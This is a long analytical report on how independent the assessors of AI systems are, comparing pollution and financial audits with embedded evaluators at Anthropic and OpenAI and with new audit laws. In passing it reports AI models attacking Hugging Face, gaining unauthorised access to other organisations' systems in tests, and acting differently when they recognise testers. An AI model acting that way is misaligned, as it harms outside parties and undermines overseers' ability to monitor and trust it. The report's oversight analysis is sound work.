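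In interviews, auditors gave Human Rights Watch examples of requests to delete findings of violations from reports, or to pass on the more serious ones orally or in separate emails. Findings passed on this way reach the client but not others who rely on the report.

If familiarity makes assessors lenient, replacing them regularly should help. The evidence from financial auditing is mixed. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied American public companies from 2008 to 2014, whose accounting firms must periodically replace the partner in charge of the audit. They found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little evidence that bringing in a new partner improved them. A small sample is unlikely to explain these results, since the study included 3,300 clients and 2,385 mandatory changes of partner, according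 to CPA Practice Advisor.

By contrast, *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang) found that audits in China were better just before and after a change of partner. The study used unusual data on the corrections that auditors made to companies' accounts, which may be a more sensitive measure of quality. The results may also differ because rotation helps more in some countries than in others.

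Both studies examine a change of partner within an accounting firm. The client can keep paying the same firm, so the new partner has much the same reason to please the client as the old one did. Gujarat went further and required plants to change audit firms after three years, but 29% of readings were still false. Rotation probably does little when the assessed party can choose the replacement.

### What developers of AI leave out

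There is much less direct evidence about AI. The largest comparison of developers and outsiders, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 sources published after release, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. It looked for evaluations of seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

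They scored the detail on each topic from 0 to 3. For example, a developer got 0 for not mentioning bias, 1 for saying only that it checked for bias, 2 for giving a test result without much explanation, and 3 for giving enough detail for readers to understand the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

These scores measure how much people report, not whether it is true. Reuel and colleagues say they did not assess whether the evaluations were sound, so a careful description of a bad test could score 3, and an excellent test that the developer kept private would score 0. Their sampling also favours outsiders. They found third-party work largely by searching for evaluations of each topic, so a paper on bias was included because it had tested for bias, while developers' reports were included whatever they covered. Some of the gap would therefore exist even if developers and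 outsiders were equally candid.

Changes over time are more informative because developers can be compared with their own past behaviour. Meta reported its bias evaluations in some detail for its early Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Industry-wide reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Developers had reported this information before, so difficulty alone cannot explain the decline.

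Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One, from a for-profit developer, said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies did not want to look bad on the environment, so "they just don't report anything". Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, and other interviewees blamed a shortage of staff and good tests.

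Dependence may therefore have a different effect in AI than it had in Gujarat. The regulator there required a reading for every pollutant, so an auditor who wanted to protect a plant had to report a false one. An AI developer can usually leave a topic out, so there is no false statement to detect. Outsiders can fill some, but not all, of these gaps by testing the model. Only 8% of the developers' reports discussed the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and third parties had published almost nothing on the subject because the developers hold most of the information.

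The comparison provides little evidence about assessors whom developers hire or invite. Reuel and colleagues considered evaluations that outsiders had carried out in cooperation with developers, such as METR's, but excluded them because they covered other subjects, such as biological weapons.

### OpenAI's two scores on FrontierMath

A dispute over a mathematics test shows how hard it is to tell from a single case whether dependence affected a result. In December 2024, OpenAI said that its model o3 could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics on which other models scored at most about 2%. The research institute Epoch AI, which created the test, published its own result for o3 in April 2025, shortly after OpenAI released the model to the public, and BusinessGhana reported that result as about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, took the discrepancy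 as a reason to scrutinise AI test scores.

There are several innocent explanations for the gap between OpenAI's 25% figure and Epoch AI's lower one, although it looks like an outsider correcting a company's exaggeration. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said when he announced the figure that it came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a great deal of computing power on each problem. OpenAI's published results in December also included a lower score. The model it later released was a different version, which an OpenAI employee, Wenda Zhou, said the company had optimised for speed and practical use, according to Candid.Technology. Epoch AI had also used an updated set of problems.

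The two scores came from different versions of o3, with different amounts of computing power, on different sets of problems. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutant at the same place in the plant as the auditor, usually within a couple of weeks. An equivalent check on OpenAI would have run the same version of o3 with the same settings on the same problems. Without that check, nobody can say how much of the gap, if any, came from OpenAI's interest in a high score. Whatever the cause, the released model scored below the 25% that a customer might have expected.

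Epoch AI, the outsider in this case, was not fully independent either. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the solutions, except those Epoch AI planned to withhold for a set of 50 problems. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and did not get it until shortly before the o3 announcement, weeks after the test became public. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that an AI company was paying for them.

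Because OpenAI had access to the solutions, some suspected that it could have trained o3 on them. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said the institute could not vouch for it before testing o3 on the withheld problems. The gap between 25% and 10% does not show whether OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions, because a model that had memorised them would probably have done well in Epoch AI's test too. A much lower score on the withheld problems than on the others would be better evidence that it did.

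OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's test, but Epoch AI still published a score well below the one OpenAI had advertised. The contract left the institute free to test any model and publish the results, which probably helped. It also let OpenAI decide when the public could learn who had paid. That affected what people knew about the test and, in this case, did more visible harm than the funding itself.

### From chimneys to algorithms

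Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings in Gujarat may not apply to other sectors or countries, so the findings don't show that 29% of favourable AI assessments are false. Many of the auditors in Gujarat sold reports for less than the cost of the work, and the plants' polluting neighbours had no easy way to check them. Effects in other fields vary widely, from a fifth of a rating category for bonds to 8% of violations in factories. The direction of the effect carries over better than its size, because in each case assessors were more favourable when they worked for the party they were assessing.

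The criteria for assessing AI systems are less settled than those in Gujarat, where the limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. This probably makes unconscious bias worse. Moore and colleagues chose cases without a clear answer because those depend on judgement, and deciding whether a developer's safeguards are "adequate" also depends heavily on judgement. Vague criteria also make bias harder to prove. A second measurement of a chimney can show that the first was false, but a second assessor who disagrees about whether safeguards are adequate may just have different standards.

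Some properties of AI systems are nearly as measurable as pollution. A second assessor could recalculate the ranking tool's selection rates from the same applications and check whether the first had reported them correctly. With enough published audits, researchers could also look for the pattern that exposed Gujarat's auditors. An unusual number of hiring tools with ratios just above 0.80, the pass mark under the four-fifths rule, would be a reason to investigate, but not proof that the auditors were cheating, because developers such as pymetrics deliberately build their models to pass. Someone would have to repeat the measurements to find out, as in Gujarat.

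AI also has fewer assessors. In the trial's first year, 42 audit firms were working in the two regions, and more of them wanted to join the reformed system than it needed. Random assignment achieves much less if only three or four organisations can examine a frontier model. Having few assessors could help because a well-known firm has more reputation to lose, but Duflo and colleagues point out that American financial auditing is very concentrated and that reputation has not been enough to keep it reliable. They also suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where it takes a long time to learn a client's business, as it would with a frontier AI company.

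More accurate reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could close a plant. Where no authority can act on an AI assessment, a developer may read an accurate and damning report and do nothing unless customers or courts force it to change.

The biggest difference may be access. Auditors in both groups of the Gujarat trial could visit the plants and take samples, so the reform mainly changed whether they did the work and reported it truthfully. An AI company can often decide what its assessors see. None of these experiments tested what happens when an assessor who reports bad news risks losing access instead of a fee. For a non-profit that accepts no payment from AI companies, dependence on access may matter more.

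## How independent are the evaluators now working inside AI companies?

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work on an AI company's premises and computers, with access closer to an employee's than a customer's. Anthropic began hosting a team from METR in October 2026, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. METR takes no fee from AI companies, but a company can withdraw the access it grants.

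### What a test of the finished model misses

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI systems covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. The paper's main example is an incident earlier that year in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so nobody testing the final version could have caught it.

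A company's staff often use a model long before the public can. During that time, a model working against its developers could do harm, for example by tampering with its successor's training. Testing only the model also doesn't show whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model is running, or how managers respond to its alarms. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, so it stood to gain if others accepted it. But METR had published a similar argument in January 2025, well before any company offered to embed evaluators.

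A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In August 2026 the nonprofit research lab Transluce reported that models behaved differently depending on who the user was, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The effect was small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not. An embedded evaluator can partly avoid this problem by reading records of what a model did during ordinary work.

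On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down, and committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators who could check that it kept its promises. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment for OpenAI. Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the minimum conditions for such arrangements.

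### METR, SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems with nearly the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Amodei said in the September essay that the redactions could cover security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but that Anthropic could not remove a finding just for being unfavourable.

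Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited publishing rights than METR, so the phrase "embedded evaluators at Anthropic" covers quite different arrangements.

Accenture's arrangement raises the most obvious conflict of interest. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the testing of Anthropic's models and safeguards, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better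 but that neither exists yet.

Besides ruling out equity, Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture is large enough that it could probably survive losing Anthropic's fee. But it also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it helps businesses and governments adopt AI. A damning report on Anthropic would reflect badly on a product that Accenture's staff use and on any client project built with it. That risk would remain even if a government paid for the evaluation.

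### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Transluce has given the clearest account of its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, examining the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing the task properly). They will see a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff, along with the models' unedited reasoning and many records of earlier training and testing. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides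 whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each Transluce staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies equipment and a workspace. Transluce controls the content of its report, subject to redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. It can tell readers if a restriction affected its conclusions and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

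Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo has previously worked with OpenAI on testing training methods meant to prevent this behaviour. If those methods failed in a way the joint work had missed, Apollo would have to report its own mistake. This is a self-review threat, though a milder one than if Apollo had designed the methods.

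METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of this work and of a second assessment, agreed only preliminarily, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

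Goodfire, by contrast, will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help monitor and debug training. Its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire wants to remain a separate company. But an assessor has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with a company that recently wanted to buy it, especially if that company might make another offer.

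### How the terms compare with the Forum's five conditions

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter in a personal capacity, including Transluce chief executive Jacob Steinhardt and a member of METR's policy staff. The letter's conditions therefore partly reflect what evaluators think they need. The table compares these conditions with the arrangements at each company.

| The Forum's condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
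|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluators control their reports, manage conflicts of interest, have no owner or significant other business among frontier AI companies, and accept no reward that depends on their findings | METR largely meets this; Accenture does not | Transluce largely meets this; Goodfire's ties are a concern |
| 2. Several organisations with different expertise cover a range of major risks and can say where they disagree | Partly met: several organisations, but METR has much more access than the others | Partly met: four organisations, all concerned with alignment and safeguards |
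| 3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, with limited redactions, and speak directly to the board | Partly met: METR can publish and can disclose redactions, but Anthropic has removed important evidence | Partly met: Transluce can go directly to a board committee but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| 4. Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including secure funding | METR has funding from elsewhere; Anthropic pays Accenture | Transluce has no fee to lose, but OpenAI controls its future access |
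| 5. Evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees doing comparable work | Nearly met for METR, but not for the others | Not met |

The first condition allows a company to pay its evaluators, but Accenture fails it because the letter rules out "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies. Goodfire is harder to judge because the letter says frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, and Anthropic's investment in Goodfire may not give it any control. METR has a good record on ownership and payment but a weaker one on personal conflicts, since one evaluator on its October assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic.

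The four organisations evaluating OpenAI cover a narrower range of risks than their number suggests. All four examine how models behave or whether safeguards would catch bad behaviour. That is a sensible place to begin after the attack on Hugging Face, but none of them is assigned to assess whether ChatGPT treats groups of people fairly or protects their privacy. Favourable reports from all four would therefore cover only one part of OpenAI's conduct, and should not count as a general ethical assessment of the company.

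The restrictions on publishing are more serious. Transluce may publish results only about released models, although it will also study at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use. Embedding is supposed to reveal what happens to models before the public can use them, but if Transluce found that the internal model deceived its users, it could not tell the public. This is worse than an ordinary redaction because it covers every finding about the model, even those that would barely help a competitor.

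Transluce will give its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can raise disputes with the committee directly. This satisfies the Forum's demand for unfiltered communication with a board, so the managers responsible for a problem cannot hide it from the directors. People outside OpenAI still have to rely on the directors to act.

Transluce says its access will be "not comparable" to an employee's. Less than two months earlier, Steinhardt had signed a letter asking for employee-level access. Accepting a weaker deal is defensible, since Transluce would have learned less by refusing and the deal lets it describe the shortfall. The two sides also intend to arrange a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. This plan is welcome, but it means Transluce will write its first report while hoping for better terms from the company it is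 writing about. OpenAI could reduce this self-interest threat by committing to the second assessment before it sees the results of the first.

### What METR learned from unpublished material

METR's reviews at Anthropic offer some evidence of what inside information adds. Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argues, among other things, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company's monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic had recently raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

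METR read a fuller internal version of the report, and its conclusions appeared on 20 October under the names of three of its staff. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

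METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk is "low", but that rating alone doesn't show whether the risk is low because the safeguards work or because the models are limited. If it is low because the models are limited, the rating will stop being reassuring as they improve, whereas working safeguards may mean that a more capable model is also safe.

Some of the examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have withheld them for security rather than to look better, since a detailed account of gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit them. Even so, this difference shows why a company's public report cannot replace an assessment by someone who has read the private one.

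METR did not yet have embedded access when it wrote this review. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed only minor wording and some details after hearing from the company. This is a point in Anthropic's favour, but the veto was still a poor arrangement because readers would never have seen a review that Anthropic blocked.

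METR had much more access for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR found the access better than it had expected. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself.

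Again, the private material changed what readers could learn. In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In its private report, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it emphasized that the speedup was below a threshold that it had nearly reached and may have exceeded.

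Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR's main analysis of Anthropic's test scores gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. The team's judgment therefore depended heavily on other evidence, much of it private.

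Anthropic's redactions removed much of that private evidence from the published report. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. If that is right, publishing them might increase the risk that METR was measuring. Outsiders cannot tell whether every redaction had this justification.

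METR's lightweight October review was published in full, but its much deeper November study had large gaps. It is plausible, though two cases can't establish it, that deeper assessments are published less fully, because an assessor who sees more secrets has more that the company can reasonably refuse to publish.

Preparing for an outside assessment can also expose faults before the assessor starts work. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 records, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. While collecting records to give METR in August, it came across a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company then searched about 481 million records and found no others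 as serious. Anthropic might have found the fourth incident anyway, but METR's involvement led it to look at those records when it did.

### Friends, funders and free tokens

Gyges published the harshest criticism of METR's role four days after Amodei's essay, before Anthropic announced any detailed terms. Some of the objections are familiar: that METR's staff have friends at AI companies, that they work in the same research centre as some of those companies' employees, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

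Gyges adds that METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. This is a strong objection to any claim that METR watches over Anthropic as a whole, but it has less force against narrower claims. For example, six people with good access can establish whether a monitoring system misses obvious attacks. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported similar results from a three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee.

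METR accepts no cash from AI companies, but Gyges points out that the free tokens it accepts would cost millions of dollars to buy. METR also has indirect links to Anthropic through the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

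A link this indirect is hard to evaluate. A donor whose wealth depends on Anthropic could prefer gentle evaluations, or could care more about preventing a catastrophe than about the share price. It is reasonable to ask METR to disclose the link, but there is no evidence that it affected a finding. METR's other funding also matters. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. An organisation with that much money depends less on any one company's goodwill than one that operates from grant to grant, provided that the money does not all come from people with the same interests.

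Friendship may be the harder problem, because embedding evaluators in a company makes it worse. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to the staff drinks "really become part of the company". The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Returning auditors reported slightly fewer violations in the factory inspections, which gives their worry some support. Six people who share an office with Anthropic's researchers for months will get to know them far better than returning auditors get to know a factory's staff.

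But Chiodo also says that auditors need "access to people, primarily", because a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. It would be hard to satisfy both of his demands completely. An assessor who interviews engineers every day will learn more than one who only reads files, but will probably also come to like some of them. A second team that reviews the evidence without working in the building might help, although it would need access to the same confidential information.

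METR's published work is its best reply to Gyges. Jurkovic and colleagues criticised Anthropic's methods, and METR's November review also disagreed with the company in part. An assessor that wanted only to please its host would be unlikely to have written either. METR has also not always accepted the role that others give it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators make its responsibility for safety easier to verify without reducing it.

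Even a perfectly independent evaluator would need settled methods, and Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that none exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature. Companies also do not yet make claims precise enough for an outsider to confirm or refute. Cotra proposes publishing the evidence so that many researchers can debate it. Anthropic's redactions therefore do more harm than they would in financial auditing, where readers at least know what tests the auditor should have applied.

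### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", and critics judged OpenAI's announcement against that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read the Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work.

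Apollo Research can speak freely only to OpenAI employees whom the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They cannot publish anything they learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

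Checking a remark before publishing it is good practice, since employees can be mistaken. But the company being assessed should not be the only one who can confirm it informally, as it sometimes will be. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning in an unrecorded meeting. Apollo could not report the claim, even as one person's account, unless OpenAI agreed that it was true. Asking OpenAI might also reveal who made the claim.

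OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both statements can be true without the arrangement being "employee-like", because an employee does not normally need the company's permission to talk to a colleague.

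Mowshowitz seems right that OpenAI chose good organisations and useful investigations when nobody was forcing it to, but has not kept Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling commitments it made under an accord at the White House and did not mention the earlier, stronger pledge. The pilots could still lead to the access Altman described, and the plan for a second assessment by Transluce suggests they might. For now, though, METR has considerably more access at Anthropic than any of the four organisations has at OpenAI.

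### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October, five weeks before it announced its assessors, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

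The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

OpenAI may have had good grounds. A company that shares secrets with outsiders needs rules about who may share what, and a well-meaning employee can break them. OpenAI may also have applied its rules more strictly because it disliked what METR was hearing. Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules said.

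Either way, the case affects how much embedded assessors can learn. An OpenAI employee who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after a dispute involving METR has a strong reason to say only what a manager has approved. The assessor may then hear only from people who are comfortable with the company's position, and can't tell how many others kept quiet. An approved list of contacts clarifies whom an assessor may talk to, but it doesn't protect an employee who says something unwelcome.

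The fourth condition in the Forum's letter protects evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, for reaching unflattering conclusions. The fifth asks for candid one-to-one conversations with staff, but neither condition explicitly protects the staff. They have more to lose than an evaluator, who may lose a project after offending OpenAI, because they may lose their salary and their career in a small industry.

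### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Amodei's essay cited banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors in a bank alongside its employees. Anthropic later compared METR's team to these resident examiners. Both groups work on the premises for long periods, see confidential records and question staff, and both risk becoming too friendly with the people they examine.

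Federal bank examiners in the United States have legal powers that METR's staff at Anthropic lack. An examiner can inspect all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. The bank cannot make the examiner leave, and corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime. If the regulator finds unsafe practices, it can order the bank to stop them. METR's staff work at Anthropic with the company's permission. They can publish criticism, but they cannot delay a model's release or require an engineer to answer a question.

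Gyges rejects the comparison because nobody can simply opt out of legally required oversight. Gyges also says that bank regulators "will send bank employees to prison", which overstates their power, since imprisoning someone takes a prosecutor and a court. But bank employees take an examiner's questions seriously partly because a prosecutor may read the answers.

Bank examiners and METR also differ in how they are funded. National banks pay for their own supervision through compulsory fees to the regulator, so banking assessors also depend on money from the parties they assess. This does less harm in banking because a bank cannot withhold the fee after a critical report. A bank can change regulators by switching to a different kind of charter, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007, but it cannot choose to have no examiner. METR takes no money from Anthropic and in that narrow sense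 is more independent than a bank examiner, although it is much less independent in what it can insist on seeing.

METR also has one advantage over a bank examiner, which is that it can publish its conclusions and say when Anthropic has removed important evidence. Examiners' reports are normally confidential, so depositors learn little from them directly. But an examiner can give orders and METR cannot. Most of METR's power comes from publishing, so redactions matter more for it than they would for an examiner.

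### Where the arrangements fall

All these arrangements are external assessments, with the partial exception of Goodfire's. Anthropic and OpenAI chose the organisations, could have turned them away, and can restrict what they publish. An assessment done on the company's computers is still external as long as outsiders write the conclusions. It is not fully independent while the company controls access, even if the assessors take no fee.

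METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to full independence. METR has no fee to lose, and it reaches its own conclusions in reports that Anthropic cannot veto. Its access might support the second of Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels in some respects, but Anthropic still has leverage because it can end the arrangement. Transluce has similar freedom to draw its own conclusions but much less access, and it cannot publish on internal-only models. Accenture is less independent because it has a fee and a large business relationship to protect.

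Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, which is internal assessment done by outsiders. Findings that Goodfire publishes in its own words would count as external assessment.

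## What do laws and standards demand of an assessor's independence?

Several laws now set conditions for independent assessors of AI systems, but only some require companies to undergo an outside assessment. The others recognise or register assessors but do not require companies to use them.

| Rule | What it covers | Is an outside assessment compulsory? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
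| New York City's Local Law 144 | Automated tools for hiring and promotion | Yes, every year | Enforceable since July 2023 |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Yes, every year | In force |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems, including most hiring tools | Only for some systems; makers of hiring tools assess themselves | The EU agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties to December 2027 or later |
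| EU code of practice | The most capable general-purpose models | Yes for companies that sign, with exceptions | In effect, but signing is voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Yes, every year | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Bodies that want the state to designate them as verifiers | No | Signed in September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 |
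| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check controls needed to comply with state law | No | Signed in September 2026; registration compulsory from 2029 |
| Connecticut's pilot | Up to five verification organisations | No | Enacted in May 2026 |
| AEF-1 | Evaluators who adopt it | No | Voluntary |

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls the Illinois act the only AI law in the United States that requires a third-party audit, but a New York City law also requires one. The frontier AI laws of California and New York State require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that developers make this commitment in their own words and have no duty to hire an auditor.

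The Illinois audit is also narrower than an ethical assessment. It checks whether a developer has followed the act's rules on publishing and carrying out a plan for catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that rejected every job applicant over the age of 50 would not meet that definition, so the New York City law matters far more to the people whom the ranking tool scores.

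### New York City's hiring law

An employer in New York City may use an automated tool to make or substantially assist a hiring decision only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The auditor must compare results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Black women. The pymetrics audit left out these combinations. The rule doesn't require a comparison by age, so a compliant audit could miss the bias against older applicants that the university team found.

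The city's rule defines an independent auditor as a person or group capable of exercising objective and impartial judgement on everything within the audit's scope. It then disqualifies anyone who

- is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool;
- has an employment relationship, at any point during the audit, with the vendor or with an employer that wants to use the tool; or
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either of them during the audit.

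The ban on past involvement has no time limit. A consultancy that chose the tool's training data could never audit it, whereas ForHumanity's rule would let it do so after twelve months. The other two bans are much weaker because they apply only during the audit, so someone who left the vendor last week could audit a tool she had never worked on. The rule does not specifically address friendships, talks about a future job, other consulting work or how long an auditor may stay, although the general test of impartial judgement might cover an extreme case.

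The employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor, who needs no licence. A vendor can commission one audit and share it with its customers, but each employer remains responsible for complying. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so if the ranking tool selected women at half the rate of men, an employer could publish that result and keep using the tool, though it would risk a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

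Few employers have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because an employer decides for itself whether its tool "substantially assists" decisions, and outsiders cannot see how recruiters use the scores. An employer that always lets a recruiter make the final choice may conclude that it needs no audit.

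Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may have stopped using them or decided that the law did not apply. Restricting auditors' financial ties cannot correct such selective reporting, because the public could see an unrepresentative set of results even if the auditors behind all 18 reports were scrupulous.

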